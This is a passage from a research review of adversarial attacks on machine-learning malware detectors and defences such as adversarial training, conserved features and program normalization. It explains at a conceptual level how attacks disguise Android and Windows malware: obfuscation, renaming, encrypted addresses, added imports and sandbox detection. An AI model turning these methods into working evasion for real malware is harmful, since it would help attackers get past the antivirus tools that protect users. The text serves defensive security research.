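The second attack, ADE, from *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020), adds or hides individual parts of an app instead of transplanting whole pieces. Scano and colleagues couldn't get it to produce any apps, so they tested files its developers had released. AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack by He and others, transplants benign code without knowledge of the detector's internals.

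| Attack | Smoke test | No fatal errors | Same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

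Some of these failures are programming mistakes, and so are weak evidence about the idea behind the attack. The first two problems with transplantation are clearly of this kind, since modest repairs got every sampled app running. ADE's problems probably are too. ADE renamed classes where the program used them but not where they were defined, and it put web addresses into registers that cannot hold text. Scano and colleagues didn't repair it, because that would have meant rewriting much of the code. But DroidBreaker alters the same broad categories of app components and does far better, which suggests that ADE's idea was workable.

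AdvDroidZero's crashes are harder to dismiss. Its apps failed because classes were missing or because code tried to access something it wasn't allowed to. Any transplantation tool has to find everything a piece of code depends on, then fit it all into an app the code wasn't written for. Better tools would make fewer mistakes, but each additional dependency could still introduce one.

Rebuilding an app can break it even if the attacker changes nothing. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps protected against repackaging, which also stopped working when Scano and colleagues took them apart and rebuilt them unaltered. In the other two cases, the monitoring tool couldn't capture all the calls, so the apps may have worked. Scano and colleagues describe all four failures as unrelated to their attack. That is fair for the two monitoring failures, but the other two are still failures for an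 attacker, because the malware no longer works after rebuilding.

The paper also grades the functional rate of all ten earlier attacks as low, medium or high. Only the grades for the three attacks in the table are based on measurements. Two attacks are graded "high" even though their designers tested nothing beyond whether the altered programs built.

### Small edits with predictable side effects

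DroidBreaker can add permissions, component declarations, web addresses and system calls that never run. It hides other features by renaming the app's own components, encrypting web addresses, and making system calls indirectly so that their names are harder to find in the code.

Before the attack, DroidBreaker applies all the candidate edits to the app and tries to build it. If the build fails, it splits the edits into smaller groups and tries again until it isolates the ones that break the build. From the rest, it keeps those that most affect the detector. This preparation is one reason its apps build so reliably.

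The edits also need little supporting code. For example, the tool adds only system calls that take no arguments, so it never has to create objects to pass to them. This makes the side effects small enough to calculate, which Pierazzi and colleagues had considered generally infeasible.

The calculation uses a matrix $E$ with a row for each feature and a column for each edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides it, and 0 if it leaves it alone. Take the earlier worked example, in which a benign API has a weight of −0.9, a second has −0.3, the class that both require has +0.4, and a benign screen has −0.7. With the features in that order, and with one edit for each API and one for the screen,

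$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^{\top}E = (-0.5,\ 0.1,\ -0.7)$$

The product gives each edit's effect on the score, including side effects. For the first API, this effect is −0.5 rather than −0.9.

If $t$ is a list with a 1 for each edit that the attacker applies, the modified app has the features

$$x' = \Pi(x + Et)$$

where $\Pi$ keeps every entry at 0 or 1. This matters when the attacker adds both APIs. The class then counts twice in $Et$, but the app either contains it or doesn't, so the score falls by 0.8 and not by the 0.4 that the separate effects would suggest. For a linear detector, Scano and colleagues pick the edits with the best separate effects, which ignores such overlaps. The method can therefore miss a good combination, although this should be rare when most edits change only one feature.

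Filling in the matrix for DREBIN takes little more than matching the text strings in each edit against the detector's list of features. Scano and colleagues are right that side effects can be computed here, but they showed this only for DREBIN and Sec-SVM, which use the same features, and only for edits they had chosen to be simple. Pierazzi and colleagues were considering arbitrary programs and much larger pieces of code, so the two claims are compatible.

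Both attacks, once the transplantation tool could build apps, evaded the two detectors every time. They differed greatly in how much they changed:

| Average change per app | DroidBreaker | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| Features, against DREBIN | 1.0 | 20.7 |
| Features, against Sec-SVM | 6.2 | 26.6 |
| App components | 8.6 | 913.5 |
| File size | +0.17% | +23.87% |

The transplantation attack was meant to change only 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM. The other changed features came from dependencies that FlowDroid added later, which the attack's estimate of side effects did not include. These counts seem to describe the attack after the first repair only. If so, some of the extra features may come from the unnecessary classes that the second repair removes.

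DroidBreaker needs as few feature changes as the simulated attack by Demontis and colleagues, which edits the feature vector directly. Sec-SVM still makes the attacker change about six times as many features as DREBIN does. Each change in DroidBreaker takes roughly one small edit, so Sec-SVM increases the work, but six edits are not much of an obstacle.

Small edits can still leave traces. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscation because it can look suspicious, whereas DroidBreaker uses it. DroidBreaker also hides its added calls behind a test of a constant, which, unlike an opaque predicate, may not survive dead-code removal. Scano and colleagues argue that plausibility and robustness to preprocessing shouldn't be strict requirements, since no study has asked analysts to judge such apps and no learned Android detector does this preprocessing. That is a reasonable description of current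 detectors, but a defender could add the preprocessing later, and the experiments don't show how many of the apps would then still evade detection.

### What the functional rate does to a success rate

Scano and colleagues also tested a black-box version that sees only the detector's score. A genetic algorithm combines the edits and is allowed up to 40 queries. After ten queries, 94% of the 2018 apps evaded DREBIN. In the test of monitored calls, 92% of the sampled apps passed, so the share that both evades detection and works is about

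$$0.94 \times 0.92 \approx 0.86$$

The same correction matters much more for AdvDroidZero, which evaded DREBIN with 84% of the apps after 40 queries. Only 56% of its sampled apps passed, so the corrected rate is just under half.

This estimate may still be too high for AdvDroidZero. Of its 100 sampled apps, 34 failed the smoke test, yet 42 of the 50 in the next test ran without fatal errors, so Scano and colleagues probably drew those 50 mainly from the apps that had passed the smoke test. If all 50 had passed it, we should also multiply by the 66% that passed, which lowers AdvDroidZero's rate to about 31%.

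The multiplication also assumes that evasive apps break as often as the average sampled app. Apps that are hard to disguise need more edits and may break more often. Counting the apps that pass both tests would avoid this assumption.

On apps from 2020 to 2022, AdvDroidZero evaded each of three detectors with only 30% to 33% of the apps after 40 queries, before any correction. DroidBreaker evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM with about 95% of the apps. Against APIGraph, a detector that groups system functions with similar purposes, its evasion rate rose from 66% after ten queries to 85% after 40. Without the detector's weights, DroidBreaker changed more than 320 components per app on average, compared with 8.6 in the white-box attack, while AdvDroidZero changed thousands.

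### How far to trust the re-run

Some of the 18 mismatches for the repaired transplantation attack could be ordinary variation, because an unmodified app can behave differently from one run to the next. It may contact a server that responds only some of the time, or show an advertisement that triggers extra calls. Scano and colleagues explored each app's screens in a fixed order and say that this makes the runs consistent, but they don't report how often two runs of the same unmodified app matched. Ling and colleagues dealt with this variation in their Windows experiments by running every original program twice.

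In other respects, the test is too lenient. It checks that each function is called again, but not the order of the calls, how often they occur or what arguments they receive. Suppose an edit damages the web address where malware sends stolen data. The app still calls the networking function, so it passes, even though the data never reaches the attacker. This is a particular concern for DroidBreaker, which encrypts web addresses. The paper's claim that the test enforces "runtime equivalence" is therefore too strong.

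Each pair of apps ran for only four minutes. Many of the servers that controlled malware from 2018 have probably shut down, so the malicious part of an app may never have become active in either version. Scano and colleagues say that the test runs most of an app's code, but they give no measurement of this.

The samples are also small. DroidBreaker's 46 passes out of 50 apps are consistent with a true rate of about 81% to 97%. For the repaired transplantation attack, 32 passes give a range of about 50% to 76%, so DroidBreaker's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the correct figure is 38 rather than 32, the evidence for a difference is borderline, so the discrepancy between the table and the text matters.

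Finally, Scano and colleagues were comparing their own attack, DroidBreaker, with its competitors. They repaired one rival attack twice, though they didn't have to, and they explain its faults in enough detail for others to check. But they investigated each of DroidBreaker's four failures and found causes outside the attack, while they don't report investigating every app that failed under the other attacks. Some of those apps may also have failed because of problems with repackaging or the monitoring tool. An independent team could settle this by rebuilding every original app without changes and running the same test on the rebuilt apps.

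The strongest result doesn't depend on these details. Apps that fail at startup don't work by any standard, and installation tests had passed them.

### Commercial scanners and the effect of a new signature

Scano and colleagues also submitted 100 apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 27% of the engines detected the original apps. After DroidBreaker modified the apps, using at most ten queries for each, the average fell to 13%.

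Any modified Android app needs a new digital signature, which by itself changes the file's fingerprint. Scano and colleagues therefore re-signed the originals without altering their code, which reduced detection to 22%. The edits should thus be judged by the fall from 22% to 13%, or about two fifths. Rebuilding the apps may account for part of that fall, since the re-signed originals weren't rebuilt.

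At a rate of 13%, about nine engines still flagged the average modified app. Scano and colleagues counted an app in the 2018 collection as malicious if more than four engines flagged it, so the average modified app would still count as malicious by that rule.

### Adding imports to Windows programs

Some researchers do not test whether the altered programs still work, because they believe the attack's design ensures it. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attack a detector that reads a Windows program's imports, the list of system functions it asks Windows to provide. They try to make malware look like a particular type of benign software, such as office or security tools. A neural network ranks the imports the malware lacks by how much they would help, and the attack adds the best ones. It never removes an import, which they say preserves the malware's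 function by design.

The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack and 30% after the attack added 20 imports, averaged over 20 training runs. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Adding 20 random imports left detection at about 87%, so the choice of imports mattered. Of the samples that evaded detection, 99% received the intended benign label.

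All of these figures come from feature vectors, in which adding an import means changing a 0 to a 1. In a real program, an added import can stop the malware from running, because Windows won't start a program if any function on its import list is missing from the victim's computer.

Dautartas and colleagues rebuilt ten malicious programs with 50 added imports each. They gave every program a new import table and redirected the original calls so that these would still reach the right functions. This is good reason to think the programs should work, but the paper reports no test in which any of them ran. The new sections could also break some malware by moving its data, as PhantomCall's new sections did.

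On VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged these ten programs fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. Dautartas and colleagues take this to confirm that import patterns influence commercial scanners. But rebuilding the programs also added sections to each file and rerouted all of its original imports, and either change could defeat a signature. To find out how much of the drop the new imports caused, they would need to rebuild the same ten programs without the 50 new imports.

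## Training experiments: does hardening against simulated attacks stop real ones?

Defenders usually harden a model by adversarial training. They attack their own model, add the evasive examples to the training data with the correct label, and retrain. Tong and colleagues repeat this until the attack finds nothing new or a fixed number of rounds has passed. In symbols, the defender looks for the model parameters $\phi$ that give the lowest average error under the worst permitted attack:

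$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(h_\phi(x'), y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ measures the error of the model $h_\phi$ on the true label $y$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of altered vectors that the simulated attacker may produce from $x$. Researchers disagree about what this set should contain.

Real attacks take much longer to run than simulated ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several attacks on a Windows malware detector in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a vector in small steps along the model's gradient, took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, a genetic attack that rewrites the file and tests it in a sandbox, took 45 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long.

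The first theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues supports training on simulated attacks, since it implies that a model that resists every permitted vector also resists every real program. But adversarial training doesn't produce such a model. It covers only the examples that the search found, and the search usually penalizes large changes, which real attackers can often make without penalty. The simulated examples may also include vectors that no working malware has, and the model may lose accuracy by learning to resist them. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How to Train your Antivirus* that defenders should train on all the changes an attacker can make to a real program, and only on those.

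### Two ways to harden a PDF detector

Tong and colleagues trained PDF detectors both ways and then attacked them with EvadeML, the genetic attack on PDFs. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, read a document's structure. Hidost is a later version of SL2013 that merges features with similar meanings and uses 961 merged features. The other two imitate PDFRate, which reads content and metadata such as keyword counts, the author's name and the file size. One uses 135 numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

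The cheap attack starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

where $f$ is the malware score and $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the vector. It adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time and repeats the search from several starting points. The expensive attack, EvadeML, ran on only 40 malicious files. With up to 20 generations of 48 variants for each file, it could still need 38,400 sandbox runs per round, and training took up to ten rounds.

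The table gives the share of 100 other malicious PDFs that EvadeML failed to get past each detector. The last column uses a repair explained below.

| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on altered vectors | Altered vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical (content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
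| PDFRate, yes/no (content) | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Hardening against simulated attacks worked clearly worse than hardening against real ones for the structure-based detectors, and slightly better for the numerical content-based one. The yes/no version of PDFRate needed no hardening. One likely reason is that an attacker can easily change how often a keyword occurs, but this version records only whether it occurs.

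EvadeML could query each hardened detector, so it adapted to the defence. However, the comparison favours the detectors trained on EvadeML, because the test used the same attack with the same settings.

Training on EvadeML barely reduced accuracy on unmodified files. Training on altered vectors kept the AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, at about 99%. But after it, Hidost and the numerical PDFRate detected far fewer malicious files at false-positive rates below about 1%, where a practical detector has to operate.

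### Finding the features that malware needs

A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. To find such features, Tong and colleagues deleted one object at a time from a malicious PDF, rebuilt the file and ran it in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survived, they ruled out that object's feature. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a benign PDF and tested the file again, which can rule out more features. Deleting an object can also remove others that the document reaches only through it, so they recorded which features disappear together.

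Different files need different objects, so the algorithm combines the results across files. It drops a feature, along with those that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it. For example, a feature that 10 files need stays if 29 others can do without it, but goes if 30 can. "Conserved" is therefore a slight exaggeration, since some malware can safely change such a feature.

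The method found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087. One is `/OpenAction/JS`, which marks a script that runs when someone opens the document. Another is `/Pages`, which lists the document's pages.

Ordinary feature selection misses many conserved features because it looks for differences between malicious and benign files. `/Pages` is common in both, so it hardly helps tell them apart, but a malicious document may not work without it. A missing author name can be a useful sign of malware only because malware writers rarely fill it in, and they can easily start doing so. When Tong and colleagues had a standard selection method choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

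A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it was a poor detector. At a false-positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of unmodified malware. The better use for conserved features is to restrict the simulated attacker, who must now satisfy

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i$$

Without this constraint, the simulated attacker can delete the script from a malicious document's vector. A real document with the resulting vector would be harmless, but training teaches the detector to call it malicious. This probably explains some of the lost accuracy. With the constraint, robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The AUC also recovered, to above 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost. The defender still needs a sandbox to find the conserved features, but not in every round of training.

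The choice of features to fix can matter a lot. Fixing only the JavaScript-related features, as an expert might, raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but left Hidost's at 53%, lower than with no fixed features. Tong and colleagues say they don't know how much small errors in the list of fixed features matter.

### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

The detectors trained on EvadeML did much worse against other attacks. Tong and colleagues tried MalGAN, which uses the detector's verdicts to train a neural network that adds benign features. MalGAN evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, but it never evaded those trained on altered vectors with conserved features fixed. EvadeML training had apparently taught the detectors to recognise EvadeML's edits rather than disguised malware in general.

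MalGAN is a vector attack. Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because it only adds features, but they built no files with it. In another test they used real files, benign PDFs into which earlier researchers had inserted malicious code. These files also evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. Some evaded even the structure-based detectors that used only conserved features, because the script was in a part of the document that those detectors don't record. Although the attack was new to the detectors, it wasn't adapted to the defence, because the earlier researchers had made the files in advance.

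A third attack disguised the keywords that PDFRate's extractor looks for. The detector that used only conserved features caught none of the disguised files. The yes/no PDFRate detector trained with the conserved features held fixed caught 98% of them, so it must have learned to use other evidence too.

### Text, network traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared cheap and realistic training in three domains, and the results differed in each.

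The text experiments used language models that classify film reviews, tweets and news. One attack misspells words and takes little compute, while the more realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. On tweets attacked with TextFooler, accuracy rose from 12% to 19% after training on misspellings and to 43% after training on synonyms. Against PWWS, a synonym attack that neither hardened model had trained on, accuracy was 18% without hardening, 28% after training on misspellings and 45% after training on TextFooler's synonyms. Training on the realistic attack therefore helped against more than one attack. Using four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap.

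Accuracy on unmodified tweets fell from 81.0% to 77.1% with misspellings and to 78.5% with synonyms, although the paper calls the effect negligible. TextFooler, the synonym attack, takes only about five times as long as the misspelling attack, so there is little reason to prefer misspellings here.

**Network traffic.** The detectors look for traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, produces examples that follow rules such as the link between the number of packets and the number of bytes, while every PGD example broke at least one rule. Yet according to the paper's table, training on either attack raised accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 71% and 85%. Training on PGD also lowered ordinary performance less. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

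This result is weaker evidence about real attacks than it seems, because FENCE also alters feature vectors and nobody sent the modified traffic over a network. One of the three detectors was barely useful to begin with. Its AUC was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

**Windows malware.** Here cheap training failed. The detector was a random forest, and the test attack was AIMED:

| Training examples | Accuracy on unmodified files | Malware still detected after AIMED |
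|---|---|---|
| no attacked examples | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| AIMED | 91.2% | 95.2% |

MoEvA2 is a genetic search over feature vectors. Increasing the number of PGD or MoEvA2 examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples that don't help at a small scale won't help at any scale. A fourfold increase is too small to establish that, but the result suggests that quantity wasn't the main problem.

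The Windows test also used a weaker form of adversarial training than the PDF experiments. The defenders retrained the model once, rather than repeatedly attacking and retraining it. A random forest has no gradient, so they computed the PGD examples on a substitute neural network. Using a substitute can't explain why training on MoEvA2 examples also failed, since MoEvA2 needs no gradient. It is also uncertain whether training on AIMED examples protects against other realistic attacks, because none were tested.

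### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the directions in which unrealistic and realistic attacks moved an example. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for text and network traffic but only 0.39 for Windows malware. In the traffic experiment, PGD broke the rules of network traffic but still exploited the same weakness as FENCE. Both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from one particular port more than any other feature.

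They also compared how far each attack moved an example, relative to the distance to the nearest benign example that the model classified correctly. For Windows malware, the average was 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is also 0.02. Distances that average 0.02 can't vary that much in a sample of this size, so the two standard deviations are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average, and a typical file may have moved much less.

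Adding domain constraints to the simulated attack didn't solve the problem. MoEvA2's constraints came partly from the Windows file format and partly from example files, including some produced by AIMED. One constraint was that the number of individual imports in a vector can't exceed the recorded total. Every constrained example was valid under these rules, but the search changed little besides byte frequencies, probably because the constraints on those were the easiest to satisfy. AIMED also changed hundreds of import features. Learned constraints can exclude impossible vectors, but they don't direct the search to the vectors a real attacker would reach.

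Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest learning constraints from realistic attack examples and building them into a fast attack such as PGD, or steering the fast attack in the directions realistic examples take. Both methods would still need some realistic examples.

### Simulating edits instead of vectors

A defender can also start with a list of edits that an attacker could make and calculate how each would change the model's input. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this for a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model takes sandbox reports as input, which list the files, registry keys, commands and system functions that a program used. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could add entries or replace names, but it couldn't remove entries or replace the names of system functions. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report.

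Training edited reports instead of programs and took 45 hours on average. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every modified program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. They point out that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't need a working program, only the input that such a program would produce.

Before hardening, an attacker allowed up to 1,000 changes evaded the malware detector with 73.8% of reports. Gradient-based training reduced this only to 72.2%. Fifteen rounds of training on the edited reports reduced it to 0%, or to 1.6% when the attacker could make up to 2,000 changes. Accuracy on unmodified reports stayed at about 99%.

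The test was adaptive, because a new attacker trained against the hardened model on programs that the model hadn't seen. But the attacker used the same kinds of edits as in training. The malware also came from only three families, which makes their common features easier to learn.

After training, the model relied more on the names of system functions, the only category where the attacker couldn't replace entries. Training had led it to use something similar to conserved features without a separate search for them. Its robustness therefore depends on the assumption that attackers can't hide these names. In the Android experiments described earlier, *DroidBreaker* hid system calls by making them indirectly. A sandbox may still record an indirect call, but the example shows why the list of permitted edits needs testing as well as the model.

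Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a given set of edits with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1 - p$. This helps to define the goal but doesn't guarantee the measured result, since a trained attacker may not be the best possible. They tested their edits by changing the sandbox's monitoring software. This shows that the altered reports can arise during a run, but not that modified malware would produce them.

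Lucas and others studied adversarial training for raw-byte models such as MalConv. According to *REPLICANT*, they compared edits that keep the program valid with edits that don't.

### A new search, and new edits

On Android, *REPLICANT* tests separately what happens when the attacker searches differently and when it has new edits. Two attackers choose pieces of benign code to add to malware. One uses the greedy search from the transplantation attack. The other learns by reinforcement learning which pieces to choose. The researchers hardened seven detectors against each attacker for 15 rounds, then tested them with both. The table gives the average attack success rates:

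| Detectors trained against | Greedy attacker succeeds | Learning attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attacker | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Learning attacker | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The paper attributes the difference to variety, since the greedy search keeps choosing from a small group of effective pieces, while the learning attacker tries many combinations before it settles on a strategy. The learning attacker also received a larger training budget every five rounds, so some of its advantage may come from the number of examples.

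Both kinds of training lowered the average F1 score on unmodified apps in the first month of testing, from 80.4 to 77.3 with greedy training and to 74.8 with the learning attacker. But over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better than the original ones, although all of them did badly as apps changed.

For the second test, the researchers trained the detectors against only half of the code pieces. The learning attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. The low attack success rates in the first table therefore don't mean the detectors can resist code they haven't trained on.

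All of these results rely on calculating how inserted code would change an app's features. If real insertions change more features than planned, as they did when Scano and colleagues re-ran the transplantation attack, the resulting apps would have feature vectors that the hardened detectors never trained on.

### When simulated attacks are enough

Simulated attacks can replace real ones in training if they exploit the same weaknesses in the model. They have to change the features that a real attacker can use, and change them enough, but the traffic experiment shows that they don't have to be valid. They should also leave alone the features that the malware needs, or the model may learn to flag harmless programs. If the remaining features don't distinguish disguised malware from benign software, more training won't help, and the defender needs better features.

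Even successful hardening can wear off when the defender updates the model. In *REPLICANT*, monthly updates with ordinary new apps raised the success rate of a fixed white-box attacker from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the updates also included newly attacked malware, the rate was 0.6%, and accuracy on unmodified apps was nearly the same as with ordinary updates alone. But this attacker didn't adapt to the new models, and one that did would probably succeed more often.

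The results for Windows are less encouraging. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that adapt to new malware each month. To resist PGD, the detectors needed adversarial training on the source data from which they adapt. Against MalGuise, which rewrites real files, adversarial training added little robustness and severely reduced ordinary detection. The undefended detector already resisted MalGuise surprisingly well, so training had less to improve.

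A defender therefore needs some real attacks to check whether the simulated ones are adequate, and generating real ones may be more practical than the time ratios suggest. At 45 seconds per file, one machine could produce 1,500 AIMED examples in about 19 hours. The defender could train on some of these and test on the rest, as well as on files from a different attack whose edits did not appear in training.

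## Program analysis as a defence, and provable robustness

Adversarial training can fail against edits that the defender didn't train on, as the *REPLICANT* experiments showed. A defender can instead undo edits before giving the program to the model, or build a model whose verdict provably can't change under certain edits.

### Reducing many variants to one form

Normalization rewrites every program into a standard form before classification. Ideally, all the versions that an attacker can make of one program end up identical, so the model has to give them the same label. These two Python fragments both add up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

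```python
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

```python
label = "draft"
s = 0
k = 1
while k <= n:
    if 2 > 3:
        s = 99
    s = s + k
    k = k + 1
print(s)
```

A normalizer can delete `label`, because nothing reads it, and the `if` branch, because 2 is never greater than 3. It can then turn the `for` loop into a `while` loop and rename the variables in order of appearance. Both fragments become:

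```python
v1 = 0
v2 = 1
while v2 <= n:
    v1 = v1 + v2
    v2 = v2 + 1
print(v1)
```

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, work out when normalization guarantees robustness. Programs can be drawn as points, with a line between two points if one of the attacker's edits turns one program into the other. Programs connected directly or through others form a group. If the attacker can make any number of edits, a model is robust on a group exactly when it gives every member the same label. A normalizer ensures this by replacing every member with the same representative.

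The model loses accuracy if a group contains programs with different correct labels. For example, it can't tell apart two programmers whose code differs only in their choice of loop. Adversarial training can't avoid this loss if every edit can be reversed. Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy under attack is then the same for both methods.

Finding the exact normal form could mean listing every variant, and the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of edits. The FastNorm tool instead applies only edits that lower a count, such as the number of `for` loops, until no such edit remains. It always finishes, but it can miss the exact normal form.

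They tested FastNorm on the two authorship models that Quiring and colleagues had attacked, using the same C++ programs. It handles 35 of the attack's 42 transformations. The table gives the share of files that each model attributed to the right author:

| Model | Unmodified code | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Random forest, normalized | 76.1% | 70.2% | 37.3% |
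| Neural network | 88.4% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| Neural network, adversarially trained | 76.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Neural network, normalized | 78.7% | 71.5% | 49.9% |

The adaptive attack starts from the normal form and uses only the seven transformations that FastNorm does not reverse, such as renaming variables to imitate another author. The original attack could also use these seven, but it probably spent much of its search on edits that FastNorm reversed. The adaptive results are therefore a better estimate of how much protection FastNorm provides. Normalization still helps, but it lowers accuracy on unmodified code by 10 to 14 percentage points.

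Normalizing the whole collection took less than 12 hours, while adversarial training took more than 20 days. Even then, the researchers had to weaken the attack used in training to save time, which may partly explain why the adversarially trained network did so badly.

FastNorm does not change names because they contain much of the evidence about authorship. Yefet and colleagues note that replacing every variable name with a placeholder makes a model completely robust to renaming, but the model can then learn nothing from names.

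### Normalizing executables

In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) tested normalization against their own attack, which rewrites a program's working instructions. Some of the rewrites, such as swapping registers or reordering independent instructions, keep the code the same length. To undo these, the normalizer looks for the equivalent version whose bytes come first in alphabetical order.

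Against one detector, this reduced the success rate of the same-length rewritings from 62% to 3% without changing accuracy on the original files. The normalizer ran for only ten iterations per file. On two test files, it took about 2,000 to reach a final form, which suggests that many files probably never reached one.

An incomplete search was enough because evasive variants are rare. Randomly rewritten malware almost never evaded the detectors, so rewriting an evasive file as nearly any other variant restores detection. But an attacker who knows about the normalizer could search for a program that still evades the model after normalization, and the experiment didn't include such an attacker.

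The researchers' other technique moves code elsewhere in the file and adds filler instructions with no net effect. A normalizer could try to delete the filler and move the code back, but opaque predicates can prevent this. If the second Python fragment tested `(n * n + n) % 2 == 1` instead of `2 > 3`, a tool that couldn't prove that this condition is always false would have to keep the line `s = 99`, and the fragments would no longer reduce to the same form.

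The normalizer could delete such code without proof that it never runs. But an attacker could then make malicious code look dead, and the normalizer would delete the evidence of malice.

Simple cleaning can also cause false alarms on benign files. Lucas and colleagues zeroed every byte in sections that contain no instructions. An older attack that only appends bytes then succeeded less than 15% of the time in most cases, but their own attack still got 92% of the malware past MalConv. Accuracy on benign files after this cleaning was 93%, and the resulting 7% false alarm rate would be far too high for an antivirus product.

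Virtualization obfuscation, which translates a program into custom instructions and adds a small virtual machine to run them, causes even more trouble. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) describes static analysis of the result as virtually impossible, and presents a tool that automates part of the recovery for one commercial obfuscator. Without such a tool, a normalizer would mostly simplify the virtual machine and leave the hidden program unchanged.

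Language models can also help recover obfuscated code. In *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025), a language model rewrote obfuscated JavaScript before a detector classified it. On one dataset, the F1 score rose from 0.855 to 0.898 for CodeBERT, a model that processes code as a sequence, and from 0.827 to 0.889 for a convolutional network. Models that process code as a graph gained less. Unlike a normalizer built from proven rules, a language model gives no guarantee that the rewritten script behaves like the original.

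### Features closer to behaviour

A detector can avoid much of this difficulty by looking at what a program does when it runs. Lucas and colleagues expect their rewritings to have no effect on dynamic analysis, because the program should still make the same system calls in the same order. Most of the evasive MalGuise files made nearly the same calls as the originals, so a detector might catch them using the same calls that were compared to check that the attack preserved behaviour.

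An attacker then has to change the recorded behaviour. Adding calls is relatively easy, and Wang and colleagues cite several attacks that evaded behavioural detectors by adding redundant ones. Removing calls is harder because the malware needs some of them. Ransomware, for instance, has to read and overwrite the victim's files, though it may be able to do this by using a different system function or dividing the work among several processes.

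Data-flow analysis tracks where values go. If an app reads the contact list, encodes it and sends the result to a server, the analysis links the contact list to the server. Adding unrelated calls doesn't remove this link. To hide it, the attacker has to pass the data through something the analysis can't follow, such as a file that another process reads. However, a legitimate backup app also sends contacts to a server, so a correctly identified flow doesn't prove that an app is malicious.

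Dynamic features also fail if the malware behaves differently during the test. Some programs look for signs of a sandbox, such as a lack of user activity, and do nothing suspicious if they find them. The recorded trace then contains no malicious behaviour for a classifier to detect. A defender can run programs for longer or force them down branches they didn't take, but this takes more time, and a forced branch may show behaviour that could never occur in normal use.

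### Detectors whose score can only rise

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to get a robustness guarantee. A defender can use any classifier with only features that are hard for the attacker to change, or a monotonic classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. A monotonic classifier's malware score never falls when a feature increases. Incer and others built a monotonic malware detector in 2018.

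The proof is short. Let $S$ be the set of features in a malicious program and $S'$ the set after an attack that only adds features, so that $S \subseteq S'$. A monotonic score $f$ satisfies

$$S \subseteq S' \ \Rightarrow\ f(S) \le f(S')$$

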